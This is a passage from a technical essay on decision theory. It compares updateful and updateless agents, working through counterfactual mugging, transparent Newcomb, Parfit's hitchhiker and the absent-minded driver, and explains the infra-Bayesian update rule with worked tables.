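|---|---|---|---|---|
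| Paying rather than refusing | −$50 | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Taking only B rather than both | −$500 | $19,990 | $0 | $19,490 |

Even with a predictor this poor, the two views lead to different choices in both puzzles, because the agent has little at stake inside the event compared with what its response can affect elsewhere.

That also makes the updateful agent's choice in transparent Newcomb easy to change in advance. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an agent can put $1,001 in escrow before it sees the boxes, and gets the money back only if it takes one box. If it then sees a full box, taking only B leaves it with $1,000,000 and taking both leaves it with $999,999, so it takes only B even after conditioning on what it sees. But the agent has to understand the problem and have a chance to commit before it looks.

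The threshold depends on how likely the observation is as well as on the predictor. Suppose Omega uses a biased coin, and asks for the $100 with probability p. Paying is then better if

2q − 1 > 0.01 × p / (1 − p).

| Probability of being asked | Paying is better if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50005 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 |

If p is above 100/101, the agent should refuse to pay even a perfect predictor. It would almost always be asked for money, and would receive the $10,000 too rarely to make up for the payments. So a confident updateless agent can refuse for the same reason an updateful one does: the worlds it can't see make up very little of its prior.

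Doubts about Omega's honesty matter too. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* about a version in which Omega demands murder instead of money, one reader objects that the agent is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. A milder doubt about the $100 version is that the agent may have met a fraud. Suppose frauds tell the same story, always ask for the money and never pay anyone. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average for each genuine game and loses $100 for each fraud, so it does worse than refusing if frauds are more than about 50 times as common as genuine games. They surely are, so an updateless agent with a realistic prior would refuse to pay.

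### Updating on some of the evidence

An agent may be able to treat only part of what it sees as an exact observation. Demski and colleagues give an example in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Omega first tosses the coin several times so the agent can estimate the bias. It then tosses the coin once more, asking the agent for $10 on heads and paying it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads.

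In the first version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration tosses it actually saw. The agent should estimate the coin's bias from those tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the second version, Omega considers every series of tosses the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have given up its $10. The agent should then pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

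Suppose the demonstration is ten tosses, all heads. Under a uniform prior over biases, the probability of this is 1/11, and the probability that the next toss is also heads is then 11/12. The chance of ten heads followed by an eleventh is therefore 1/12, so being willing to pay after ten heads has an expected cost, under the prior, of about 83 cents in either version. In the first version, this willingness brings in money only when ten heads precede a tail, so its expected benefit is about 76 cents. In the second, it raises the chance of a payment on every tail, so its expected benefit is about $4.55.

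So the agent refuses in the first version and pays in the second, on the same evidence. In the first version, its response to ten heads doesn't affect worlds where the demonstration went differently, so it can discard those worlds and condition on the ten heads, as long as it doesn't also condition on the final toss. In the second version, it can't condition on the ten heads or the final toss.

### What happens to a rare exception when one splits the agent

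Garrabrant's claim was about ways of splitting an agent into parts, and an exception in the traveller's weather shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose a rainmaker sometimes comes to town. He makes it rain if the traveller's policy is to carry an umbrella in rain, and keeps the sky clear otherwise. The traveller's table gets a third column:

| | Rain | Sun | Rainmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | us | ur |
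| Never carry | nr | ns | ns |
| Carry only in rain | ur | ns | ur |
| Carry only in sun | nr | us | us |

The rainmaker's column guarantees neither rain nor sun, so assuming either one deletes it. Putting the rain and sun parts back together therefore leaves his column out. This happens whether he comes once in a thousand years or nearly every day, because each assumption either keeps a whole column or deletes it.

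This supports Garrabrant's complaint about the updateful split, but his standard recipe for building the updateless team has the same problem because it starts from the tables made by assumption. Those tables no longer include the rainmaker's column, and the recipe doesn't restore it.

To do better, one has to build the rainy-day subagent another way. One can keep all three of the original columns and treat the sunny-day choice as part of the environment:

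| Rainy-day subagent | Rain | Sun, partner carries | Sun, partner doesn't | Rainmaker, partner carries | Rainmaker, partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in rain | ur | us | ns | ur | ur |
| No umbrella in rain | nr | us | ns | us | ns |

This subagent isn't powerless outside rain, because in the last two columns its choice decides whether the day is rainy or sunny. But its power there matters only as much as the rainmaker does, and with probabilities and payoffs one can say how much that is. Use the earlier payoffs for the heavier umbrella, −7 for carrying it and −10 for a soaking. Suppose the rainmaker comes with probability r, the chance of rain is 0.3 when he stays away, and the traveller leaves the umbrella at home in sunshine. Carrying in rain then saves 3 points on a naturally rainy day and costs 7 on a day when the rainmaker comes:

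ΔV = 0.3 × (1 − r) × 3 − 7r.

Carrying is the better response when r is below about 11 percent. When r is 1 percent, the rainmaker lowers the advantage of carrying from 0.9 to 0.82. Here we can describe the subagent as having a very small effect elsewhere, as Garrabrant wanted, and this effect shrinks smoothly as r goes to zero.

An agent that conditions in the ordinary way also does better than the split by assumption. When it sees rain, it keeps every rainy world, including those that the rainmaker caused. It loses only the comparison with the sunny day it would have had under another policy. The updateful traveller therefore carries the umbrella whatever r is, which is right for r up to 11 percent and wrong above that. Much of the "all or nothing" complaint applies to deleting whole columns, which is cruder than conditioning.

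### How much can conditioning lose?

A defender of conditioning can get a guarantee from the same formula. Suppose the updateful agent picks one response and the prior favours another. The first response must be at least as good inside the event, so p̄ · Δu counts in its favour. Only the omitted terms can count against it. The agent's loss is whatever remains of them after subtracting that advantage, so

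loss ≤ |ū − v̄| · |Δp| + (1 − p̄) · |Δv|.

If utilities run from 0 to 1, and the response can change the probability of the event by at most 0.01 and the value outside the event by at most 0.02, then conditioning loses at most 0.03. This holds for any number of responses, because the bound only requires comparing the response the agent picks with the best one.

The bound counts against part of what Garrabrant says. His two ways of describing an agent differ as soon as observation is inexact, but they don't immediately give different advice. As the effects outside the event grow from zero, both agents choose the same act until the terms that conditioning omits outweigh the one it keeps. At that point the two acts are equally good by the prior, so the loss from ignoring the change in advice starts at zero, even when the change is abrupt. Refusing to pay Omega costs an average of $10 when the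 predictor is right 50.6 percent of the time, and $4,950 when it is perfect.

An agent also gains nothing just by describing itself as a team. If it treats a small effect on the tails worlds as no effect, as Garrabrant suggests an agent might, it drops the same terms as the updateful agent and makes the same choice. The advantage of the updateless calculation is that it includes these terms, so the agent can check whether dropping them is safe. An agent that has conditioned on heads can't check this because it has already removed the tails worlds from its calculation.

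To use this advantage, the updateless agent has to estimate the omitted terms. Write D for their true sum and D′ for the agent's estimate. The agent chooses by the sign of p̄ · Δu + D′ instead of p̄ · Δu + D. It chooses wrongly only if these have opposite signs, and then it loses at most the difference between D and D′. Conditioning is equivalent to estimating D as zero, so the updateless agent has the better guarantee if and only if D′ is closer to D than zero is.

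### Why rare observations are the dangerous case

An effect that is small in absolute terms can still be large compared with p̄ · Δu, the only term that conditioning keeps. If the event is rare, p̄ is close to zero and this term almost disappears from the sum. The other two terms do not shrink with p̄, and outside influence gets slightly more weight because its factor is 1 − p̄.

Take the researcher with the computer virus. Once the virus is out, paying costs the agent $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million. Suppose that being willing to pay raises the probability of a release by one percentage point:

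| Probability of release if the agent would refuse | Probability if it would pay | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $75 million | $51 million |
| 1% | 2% | $1.5 million | $2 million |

Paying is the worse policy whenever it makes a release more than one and a half times as likely. If releases are common, a one-point increase in their probability stays below that threshold, so the agent should pay, and conditioning gives it the right answer. If releases are rare, the same increase doubles their probability, and the agent should refuse. A choice can easily make a rare event several times as likely while adding very little to its absolute probability.

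Almost anything an agent sees is rare when described in enough detail. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, and an agent that remembers its whole past has observed something far less likely than that. An agent that conditions on everything it knows is therefore always responding to a rare event, and small effects on other worlds are enough to change which response is best.

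The loss from any one of these responses is tiny because each rarely applies, but the losses can add up. Suppose a shopkeeper's customers pay late and offer one of 1,000 equally likely excuses. Accepting the excuse he hears saves him an argument that would cost him $100. But customers are good at guessing which excuses he would accept, and each excuse he would accept costs him 20 cents on days when he hears a different one.

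A small bound on the loss from each response doesn't guarantee a small total loss, because a large loss can be divided among many observations. By the prior, being willing to accept one particular excuse saves the shopkeeper an average of 10 cents and costs him almost 20, so the mistake loses him about 10 cents. But the updateful shopkeeper accepts whichever of the 1,000 excuses he hears, because on the day it saves him $100. Every day he saves the $100 and loses $199.80 through the other 999 excuses, so he ends up $99.80 worse off than if he had accepted none.

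Rare observations are just as dangerous for an updateless agent that misjudges its influence. Suppose customers can't guess anything about the shopkeeper, but he believes that they can and that each excuse he would accept costs him 20 cents. He rejects every excuse and has a $100 argument every day for nothing. His 20-cent error about worlds he doesn't see outweighs $100 in the world he does see, because he gives the excuse he hears a weight of only one in a thousand. If there were a million possible excuses, an imaginary cost of a fiftieth of a cent would be enough.

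## Can an update keep account of the worlds it removes?

When an agent conditions on an observation, it deletes the worlds the observation rules out, along with any record of what they contributed to its plan's expected utility. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor published an update rule that deletes those worlds but keeps the record, as part of a theory they call infra-Bayesianism.

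Infra-Bayesianism was designed for agents that cannot settle on a single prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so any list of exact hypotheses the agent can handle is unlikely to include the truth. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has a set of priors, with no probabilities over the set, and judges each act by the prior under which that act does worst.

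### The rule, step by step

Let f(w) be the utility an act yields in world w, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of the act is its lowest expected utility under any prior P in the set:

h(f) = min over P of Σ P(w) · f(w), summing over all worlds w.

The update needs two more functions. The *likelihood function* L(w) is the chance that world w produces the observation. If the agent sees plainly that an event holds, L is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. For the faulty rain sensor, L is 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in sunshine. The *off-event value* g(w) is the agent's utility in world w if the agent does not make the observation.

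The agent first glues f and g together into Lf + (1 − L)g, which gives the utility of each world when the agent gets f if it makes the observation and g if it doesn't. It then takes the worst-case score of this combination, h(Lf + (1 − L)g). Next it subtracts the score it would get if f were 0 everywhere. Finally it divides by the gap between the scores for f = 1 and f = 0:

h(f | L, g) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

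The last two steps only fix the scale, so that f = 0 scores 0 and f = 1 scores 1. The second step determines the ranking of acts, and it scores a whole plan by the original set of priors. An agent that updates this way is therefore dynamically consistent, ranking its options as it would have ranked them beforehand, as long as g correctly describes what happens elsewhere.

With a single fixed prior, the minimum has only one candidate and h is an ordinary expectation E. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the top line becomes

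E(Lf) + E((1 − L)g) − E((1 − L)g) = E(Lf).

The denominator becomes E(L) in the same way. Since g has cancelled, the updated score is E(Lf)/E(L), which is Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this reduction on a working agent. They gave it a single mixture of hypotheses and ran it beside an ordinary Bayesian agent on four gambling problems, each with two arms that paid out at unknown rates. The two agents' results were identical.

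### When the deleted world decides the choice

With more than one prior, g need not cancel, because the prior that is worst for one act may not be worst for another. Suppose there are three worlds, a, b and c, and the agent has two priors:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second prior | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent learns that the world is a or b. It can choose a steady act, worth 0.5 in both, or a risky act, worth 0.2 in a and 1 in b. World c is no longer possible, but the best act depends on what it was worth:

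| | First prior | Second prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady act, c worth 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risky act, c worth 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Steady act, c worth 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Risky act, c worth 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

If c is worth 1, the agent does well under the second prior, which makes c very likely. The worst case is then the first prior, under which its observation means a, and the steady act does better there. If c is worth nothing, the second prior becomes the worst case for the steady act, and the risky act is slightly better. The better act changes when c is worth 0.05, so the agent can't ignore c just because things go badly there.

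The agent can also update the priors themselves, as Aryal and colleagues' agent does. For each prior, it deletes the probability given to the ruled-out worlds and adds an *offset* equal to the utility those worlds would have contributed. If c is worth 1, the first prior becomes a weight of 0.6 on a with an offset of 0.4, and the second becomes a weight of 0.2 on b with an offset of 0.8. The rule then subtracts 0.4 from both offsets and divides everything by 0.6. The first prior ends up certain of a, with no offset. The second has a weight of one third on b and an offset of two thirds.

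The result is no longer a set of probability distributions, because the second set of weights does not sum to one. But it contains everything the agent needs to choose, and c does not appear in it. The agent can update the result again when it learns something else, and if g stays the same, the order of the observations makes no difference.

### How much is at stake

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation. This update instead divides by h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g), the gap between the best and worst scores the agent could get from the observed event, given what happens elsewhere. Kosoy and Diffractor interpret this gap as how much the agent cares about the event.

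In the example, the divisor is 0.2 if c is worth nothing and 0.6 if c is worth 1. These are the lowest and highest probabilities that the two priors give the event. After rescaling, the steady act scores 0.5 in both cases, while the risky act scores 0.6 if c is worth nothing and 0.2 if c is worth 1.

The divisor can be zero even when one prior makes the event likely. If the second prior is instead certain of c, and c is worth nothing, the worst-case score is zero whatever the agent does in a or b. The divisor is then zero and the update is undefined, although the first prior still gives the event a probability of 0.6. If c is worth 1, the divisor is 0.6 and the agent can update normally.

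An agent may also assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is a set of priors. It then updates each set separately and weights it by its prior probability times its divisor, much as Bayes' rule weights a hypothesis by its prior probability times its likelihood. A hypothesis with a divisor of zero gets no weight, so the agent decides using only the hypotheses under which its choice still matters.

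### What goes wrong when one conditions every prior

The obvious way to update a set of priors is to condition each one. In the three-world example, this makes the first prior certain of a and the second certain of b. The steady act then has a worst case of 0.5 and the risky act 0.2, so the agent always chooses the steady act. That choice is a mistake by the original priors whenever c is worth less than 0.05.

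*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a starker example. An agent has to guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, after seeing a clue that is also 0 or 1. It knows that the digit is 1 with probability two thirds, but not how the clue relates to the digit. The best rule it can choose before seeing the clue is to guess 1 whatever the clue is, which is wrong a third of the time.

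Once the agent has seen the clue and conditioned every prior, some priors make it certain that the digit is 1, others make it certain that the digit is 0, and the rest give every probability in between. Tossing a coin now has the best worst case, since it is wrong half the time whatever the digit is. This happens with either clue, so the agent knows beforehand that it will abandon its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this. Suppose the agent sees clue 0 and would have guessed 1 on clue 1. Then g is 1 in clue-1 worlds where the digit is 1, and 0 in clue-1 worlds where the digit is 0. Guessing 1 on clue 0 gives a total score of two thirds under every prior. Tossing a coin could score as little as one third, if the digit is 1 exactly when the clue is 0, and guessing 0 could score nothing. So the agent guesses 1, as it had planned.

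For Grünwald and Halpern, whether conditioning is right depends on when an imagined bookie, who wants to hurt the agent, picks a prior from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the clue appears, the best advance rule remains best afterwards. If the bookie can pick after seeing the clue, conditioning is right, because the bookie can use the clue too. The infra-Bayesian update suits the first game, which is the natural model for an agent that is unsure about a fixed fact, such as how the clue relates to the digit, because that fact does not change when the agent looks.

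They also prove that conditioning gives an optimal rule if the set of priors is *rectangular*, a condition from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the observations from one prior and the probabilities given each observation from any others. Making the three-world set rectangular requires adding the priors (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The steady act then has the better worst case whatever c is worth, with 0.10 against 0.04 if c is worth nothing and 0.70 against 0.52 if c is worth 1.

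An agent could therefore avoid the conflict by adding priors until its set is rectangular, but it may lose knowledge. In the guessing problem, the smallest rectangular set that includes all the agent's priors contains every possible distribution, so the agent would no longer know that the digit is 1 two thirds of the time.

### A bet that depends on a colour nobody drew

Many people's choices seem to depend on the value of outcomes that did not happen. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) adapts a problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. The agent then bets on black or red for a prize of 1. A yellow ball would have paid nothing in one version of the problem and 1 in the other.

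In the original problem, where people choose before any draw, they typically prefer black in the first version and red in the second. Both preferences favour the bet whose chances they know. Hanany and Klibanoff reproduce them with a set of priors in which the probability of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12:

| Payoff on yellow | Worst case for black | Worst case for red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
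| 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

An agent that conditions every prior on "not yellow" gets a worst-case probability of 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so it bets on black in both versions and breaks its plan in the second. Another rule is to keep only the priors that made the observation most likely. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines maximum-likelihood rules of this kind. Here the remaining prior gives red a probability of 5/12, which becomes 5/9 after conditioning, so the agent bets on red in both versions and breaks its plan in the first.

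The infra-Bayesian rule keeps both plans. If yellow pays nothing, black scores 4/7 and red scores 3/7. If yellow pays 1, black scores 4/9 and red scores 5/9, the same scores maximum likelihood gives.

Hanany and Klibanoff instead condition only some of the priors, and which ones depends on the agent's plan and the options it has. To show that the selection can't be the same every time, they add a third bet that pays 19/36 on either black or red and leaves the yellow payoff unchanged. To stay with its plan, the agent must give black an updated probability of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second. No single updated set meets both requirements, so any dynamically consistent rule for these preferences has to depend on something besides the observed event, which in the infra-Bayesian rule is g.

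One might doubt that the agent should stay with its plan. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, considers an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. An agent that is at first indifferent between betting on red and on blue learns that the ball drawn isn't green. Dynamic consistency requires it to remain indifferent, because neither bet pays on green. But the news also suggests that the urn has more blue balls than green, so blue now seems the better bet.

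A Bayesian who considers every split of the 60 balls equally likely also draws that conclusion, but she remains indifferent. If she had learned nothing about the split from the news, she would give blue a probability of only about 45 percent. The shift towards urns with many blue balls raises it to one half. Evidence that there are more blue balls therefore isn't enough to justify changing the plan. The agent in Suleymanov's model changes it because it distrusts its first guess and moves to the prior that fits the news best, an urn with no green balls, which makes blue twice as likely as red. The model may be right as a description of people. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which about one in five people who were neutral towards unknown odds violated dynamic consistency.

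### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, unlike the cases so far, the agent's response affects whether it makes the observation. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her once they arrive. When he reaches the city, he no longer needs her, and paying only costs him money.

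Diffractor worked through the case in reply to a reader who couldn't see how the theory would handle it. Suppose the driver is right 99 percent of the time. Death is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. The hitchhiker observes that he is alive in the city, so g is the value of dying in the desert, which is 0. The glued scores are

- paying: 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.396;
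- refusing: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005.

The hitchhiker therefore pays. Each policy has a single distribution, not a set of priors. The earlier cancellation does not apply because it required one fixed distribution, and he is comparing two. He must also not divide each policy's score by that policy's own chance of survival. That is the updateful comparison, which gives 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, so he would refuse.

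The value of g also matters here. If death were worth d, paying would score 0.396 + 0.01d and refusing would score 0.005 + 0.99d. Paying is better if d is below about 0.399, just under the value of surviving and paying. The hitchhiker should pay because the worlds he has escaped are so bad, and an agent that forgot how bad they were would have no reason to pay.

### Translating the problem into causal form

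The calculation used a separate distribution for each policy. Practical learning algorithms are easier to design when the environment reacts only to the agent's actions. Kosoy and Diffractor therefore translate problems where the environment depends on the agent's policy into a set of environments that react only to its actions. They call this causal form. Each environment has one built-in prediction of the agent's policy, and if the agent ever acts against that prediction, it receives a very large reward, which they call Nirvana. An agent that judges by the worst case never counts on this reward, so in effect it considers only the environments whose predictions are correct.

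For the hitchhiker there are two environments. In one the driver expects him to refuse, and he reaches the city 1 percent of the time. In the other she expects him to pay, and he reaches it 99 percent of the time. Write N for the utility of Nirvana:

| | Driver expects refusal | Driver expects payment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, N = 100 | 1 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Refuse, N = 100 | 0.005 | 99 | 0.005 |
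| Pay, N = 1 | 0.01 | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse, N = 1 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

With N = 100 the translation reproduces the original scores. With N = 1 he still pays, but the margin shrinks from 0.391 to 0.005. He also pays for the wrong reason, because the worst case for paying is now the environment where the driver expects him to refuse. Diffractor warns that small changes to such a problem can make the agent choose wrongly after the translation.

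If the driver predicts perfectly, the translated calculation gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay. In the environment where she expects him to refuse, he never reaches the city, so both policies score zero there, and zero is the worst case for both. The untranslated calculation still favors paying, with a score of 0.4 against 0 for refusing.

A problem passes Diffractor's test if a mispredicted agent would have a good chance of reaching the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. The agent would always reach that situation in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and would reach it half the time in counterfactual mugging. In transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, the misprediction itself keeps the agent from reaching it. If Nirvana is made infinitely good, any chance above zero is enough, but Parfit's hitchhiker still fails the test when the driver predicts perfectly.

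### What the agent has to know

An agent has to know g to update this way. With one fixed prior, a mistake about g does no harm, because g cancels. With several priors, an error of at most ε in g can change an act's glued score by up to ε times the highest probability that any prior gives to not making the observation. Since the agent compares two scores, it can lose up to twice that much. In the three-world example, an agent that thinks c is worthless when it is worth 0.1 chooses the risky act, which scores 0.16, over the steady act, which scores 0.18.

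Such errors matter most when the observation is rare, as with the shopkeeper's excuses. An account of the deleted worlds protects the agent's plan only to the extent that the account is accurate.

Computing g can also take a lot of work. Aryal and colleagues set it equal to the function that scores complete histories, so the agent has to calculate the expected return of every branch it has ruled out. They limit the computation by restricting the agent to problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and by storing only the members of the set that can ever be the worst case.

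Their experiments show little about how useful the record itself is. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough, but it knows the whole set-up from the start and never needs to update. Another experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In some worlds, the better arm also carries a risk of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in such a world.

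When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 9.6, against 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that had put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior by 0.4. These comparisons measure the benefit and the drawback of planning for the worst case. Measuring the value of the offsets would require a comparison with an agent that plans for the worst case but discards the offsets.

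The agent's own conduct is part of g too. Kosoy and Diffractor introduce their rule with an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has no probabilities for the two possible environments. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the actual result and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin landed tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

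| Says on tails | Says on heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent discards the tails worlds, either answer could earn 1 or 0, so it has no reason to prefer one. If it remembers that it would have said "tails" on tails, it should say "tails" now, which raises its worst case from 0.25 to 0.5. But if it would have said "heads" on tails, it should say "heads", which raises its worst case from 0 to 0.25. The agent therefore can't work out its best answer to heads until it knows what it would have said on tails, even though it doesn't affect the coin and neither answer affects what it earns when the coin lands the other way.

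## Can each response be chosen on its own, or only the whole policy?

When an agent's best answer to heads depends on what it would have said on tails, the agent can take its answer to tails as given and look for the best answer to heads, or it can choose both answers together. Both methods use the prior to evaluate answers, so both count as updateless. The agent chooses a single response in the 2009 version of Dai's theory and the whole policy in the 2010 revision.

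Choosing each response on its own leaves far fewer options to compare. With two actions and 20 possible observations, an agent that has made its observation has only two responses to compare, but there are more than a million policies. However, a single response doesn't determine what happens in all the worlds the agent is still considering, so the agent also needs some account of how it would respond to the other observations.

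### Supposing "if I see o, I do a"

An updateful agent that uses conditional probabilities scores an action a by how well it expects things to go given that it sees o and does a. An updateless agent wants to suppose only that it does a *if* it sees o, without supposing that it sees o. Garrabrant has examined how a prior should change to fit this supposition.

The obvious way is to condition on the event "not o, or a", which deletes only the worlds where the agent sees o and does something else. Suppose o and a are independent and each has probability 1/2:

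| | Prior | Conditioning on "not o, or a" | Garrabrant's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o, and the agent does a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o, and it does something else | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Not o, and it does a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Not o, and it does something else | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Conditioning leaves three equally likely cases, and o holds in only one of them, so the probability of o falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Garrabrant objects that the agent's choice of action should not change how likely the observation is.

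This shift can lead to bad choices. The traveller with the heavier umbrella scores −7 for carrying it and −10 for a soaking, and he leaves it at home in sunshine. The chance of rain is 0.3. If he is 90 percent sure that he would carry the umbrella in the rain, conditioning on "no rain, or I carry it" lowers the probability of rain slightly, to 0.28, for an expected score of about −1.9. Conditioning on "no rain, or I leave it" removes most of the rainy worlds, so the probability of rain falls to 0.04 and the expected score rises to −0.4. He therefore plans to leave the umbrella at home in the rain, only because he thought he was unlikely to do so.

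Garrabrant argues for the last column of the table, which keeps the probability of o at 1/2 and moves all of it to worlds where the agent does a. Among the distributions where a has probability 1 given o, he looks for the Q closest to the prior P, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w)). This is infinite if Q rules out a world that P allows, so he first requires a to have probability x given o, finds the closest Q, and then lets x approach 1. Swapping P and Q in the formula gives the 1/3 answer. Both versions reduce to ordinary conditioning when the agent conditions on an event. Garrabrant prefers his version partly because one usually varies the second distribution in this formula, but mainly because it doesn't change the probability of o.

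It leaves a good deal else alone too. On this reading, the score of doing a on seeing o is

P(o) · E(U | o and a) + P(not o) · E(U | not o).

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would after conditioning on o. It still includes the worlds where it doesn't see o, but it treats its response as having no effect on them or on their probability. These are the two conditions for an exact observation, and the agent assumes them whether or not they are true. It would refuse to pay Omega and would take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, which Garrabrant recognises as a problem.

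To fix this, he suggests counting the predictor's model of the agent as a second instance of the agent and making the supposition about both instances at once. If the modelled agent also takes only box B when it sees B full, the predictor fills the box. But the agent has to know beforehand where all its instances are, which Garrabrant finds unsatisfying.

### Two copies that must choose differently

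Dai's first version takes Omega's prediction into account, but he found that it fails in a simple coordination game. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

The copy that sees 1 asks what would follow if it chose A. The other copy runs the same program on a different input, so the answer isn't obvious. Suppose A on 1 implies A on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 implies B on 2, and the copies get nothing either way. Suppose instead that A on 1 implies B on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 implies A on 2, so both actions seem to lead to $10. The copy is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

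An agent that chooses a policy compares these four:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them, such as alphabetical order. Since the copies run the same program, they both choose "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy then looks at its number and follows the policy, so the two copies take different actions. The first method also has to break a tie, but it does so between actions, so both copies choose the same action and fail.

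Some readers of Dai's post thought the theory needed no repair, because the numbers 1 and 2 are not really symmetrical and a copy might find it natural to pair 1 with A and 2 with B. This pairing would win the game, but it is already a rule for both numbers, which is a policy. Dai replied that one can of course find a way to win, but he wanted to know whether an agent could win by considering only what each of its outputs implies.

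He also pointed out that his revision is limited to players with the same program and the same preferences. Two agents with different programs may list the policies in different orders. Each could then choose a different one of the two winning policies, and both would get nothing.

### A team that no member can improve

One can treat each response as a subagent, as in the theory of frames. The subagents then form a team whose members all receive the same payoff, the prior value of the whole policy. Game theorists call a combination of choices a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The best policy is always an equilibrium of this team, since any change that raised one member's payoff would raise the value of the whole policy. But a policy can be an equilibrium without being the best.

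Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent the result and asks it to say A or B. It can predict what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays according to both answers:

| | B on tails | A on tails |
|---|---|---|
| B on heads | $10 | $0 |
| A on heads | $0 | $1 |

If the agent's policy is to say A both times, changing only one answer costs it the dollar, so an agent that takes one answer as given will keep the other and never get the $10. The infra-Bayesian agent with its own coin can get stuck in the same way if its policy is to say "heads" whatever the coin shows.

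This can't happen if the value of the policy is a sum with one term for each response. The proof that conditioning and choosing a policy agree produced such a sum, but a sum is possible even when observation isn't exact. Each excuse the shopkeeper would accept costs him the same amount on other days, whichever other excuses he would accept. If he considers one excuse at a time and judges by the prior, he rejects each one and ends up with the best policy without comparing whole policies. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can also choose its response to Omega's request separately.

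Conditioning can therefore lead to the wrong choice if a response affects worlds where the agent doesn't make the observation. Choosing each response separately using the prior leads to the wrong choice only if the effect of one response also depends on another. An agent that can rule out such interactions can choose its responses separately, which takes less computation than comparing whole policies.

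### The absent-minded driver

A single entry in a policy can also take effect more than once. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein posed a well-known puzzle about this in 1997. In the version in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), a driver reaches junction X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to junction Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. The junctions look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

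*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes absent-mindedness from ordinary forgetfulness, in which the agent still has a separate rule for each decision. An absent-minded agent has one rule that governs several decisions. The driver's only observation is "I am at a junction", so he can't plan to continue at X and exit at Y.

He can toss a coin, though. If he continues with probability c at any junction, his expected payoff is

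V(c) = (1 − c) · 0 + c(1 − c) · 4 + c² · 1 = 4c − 3c².

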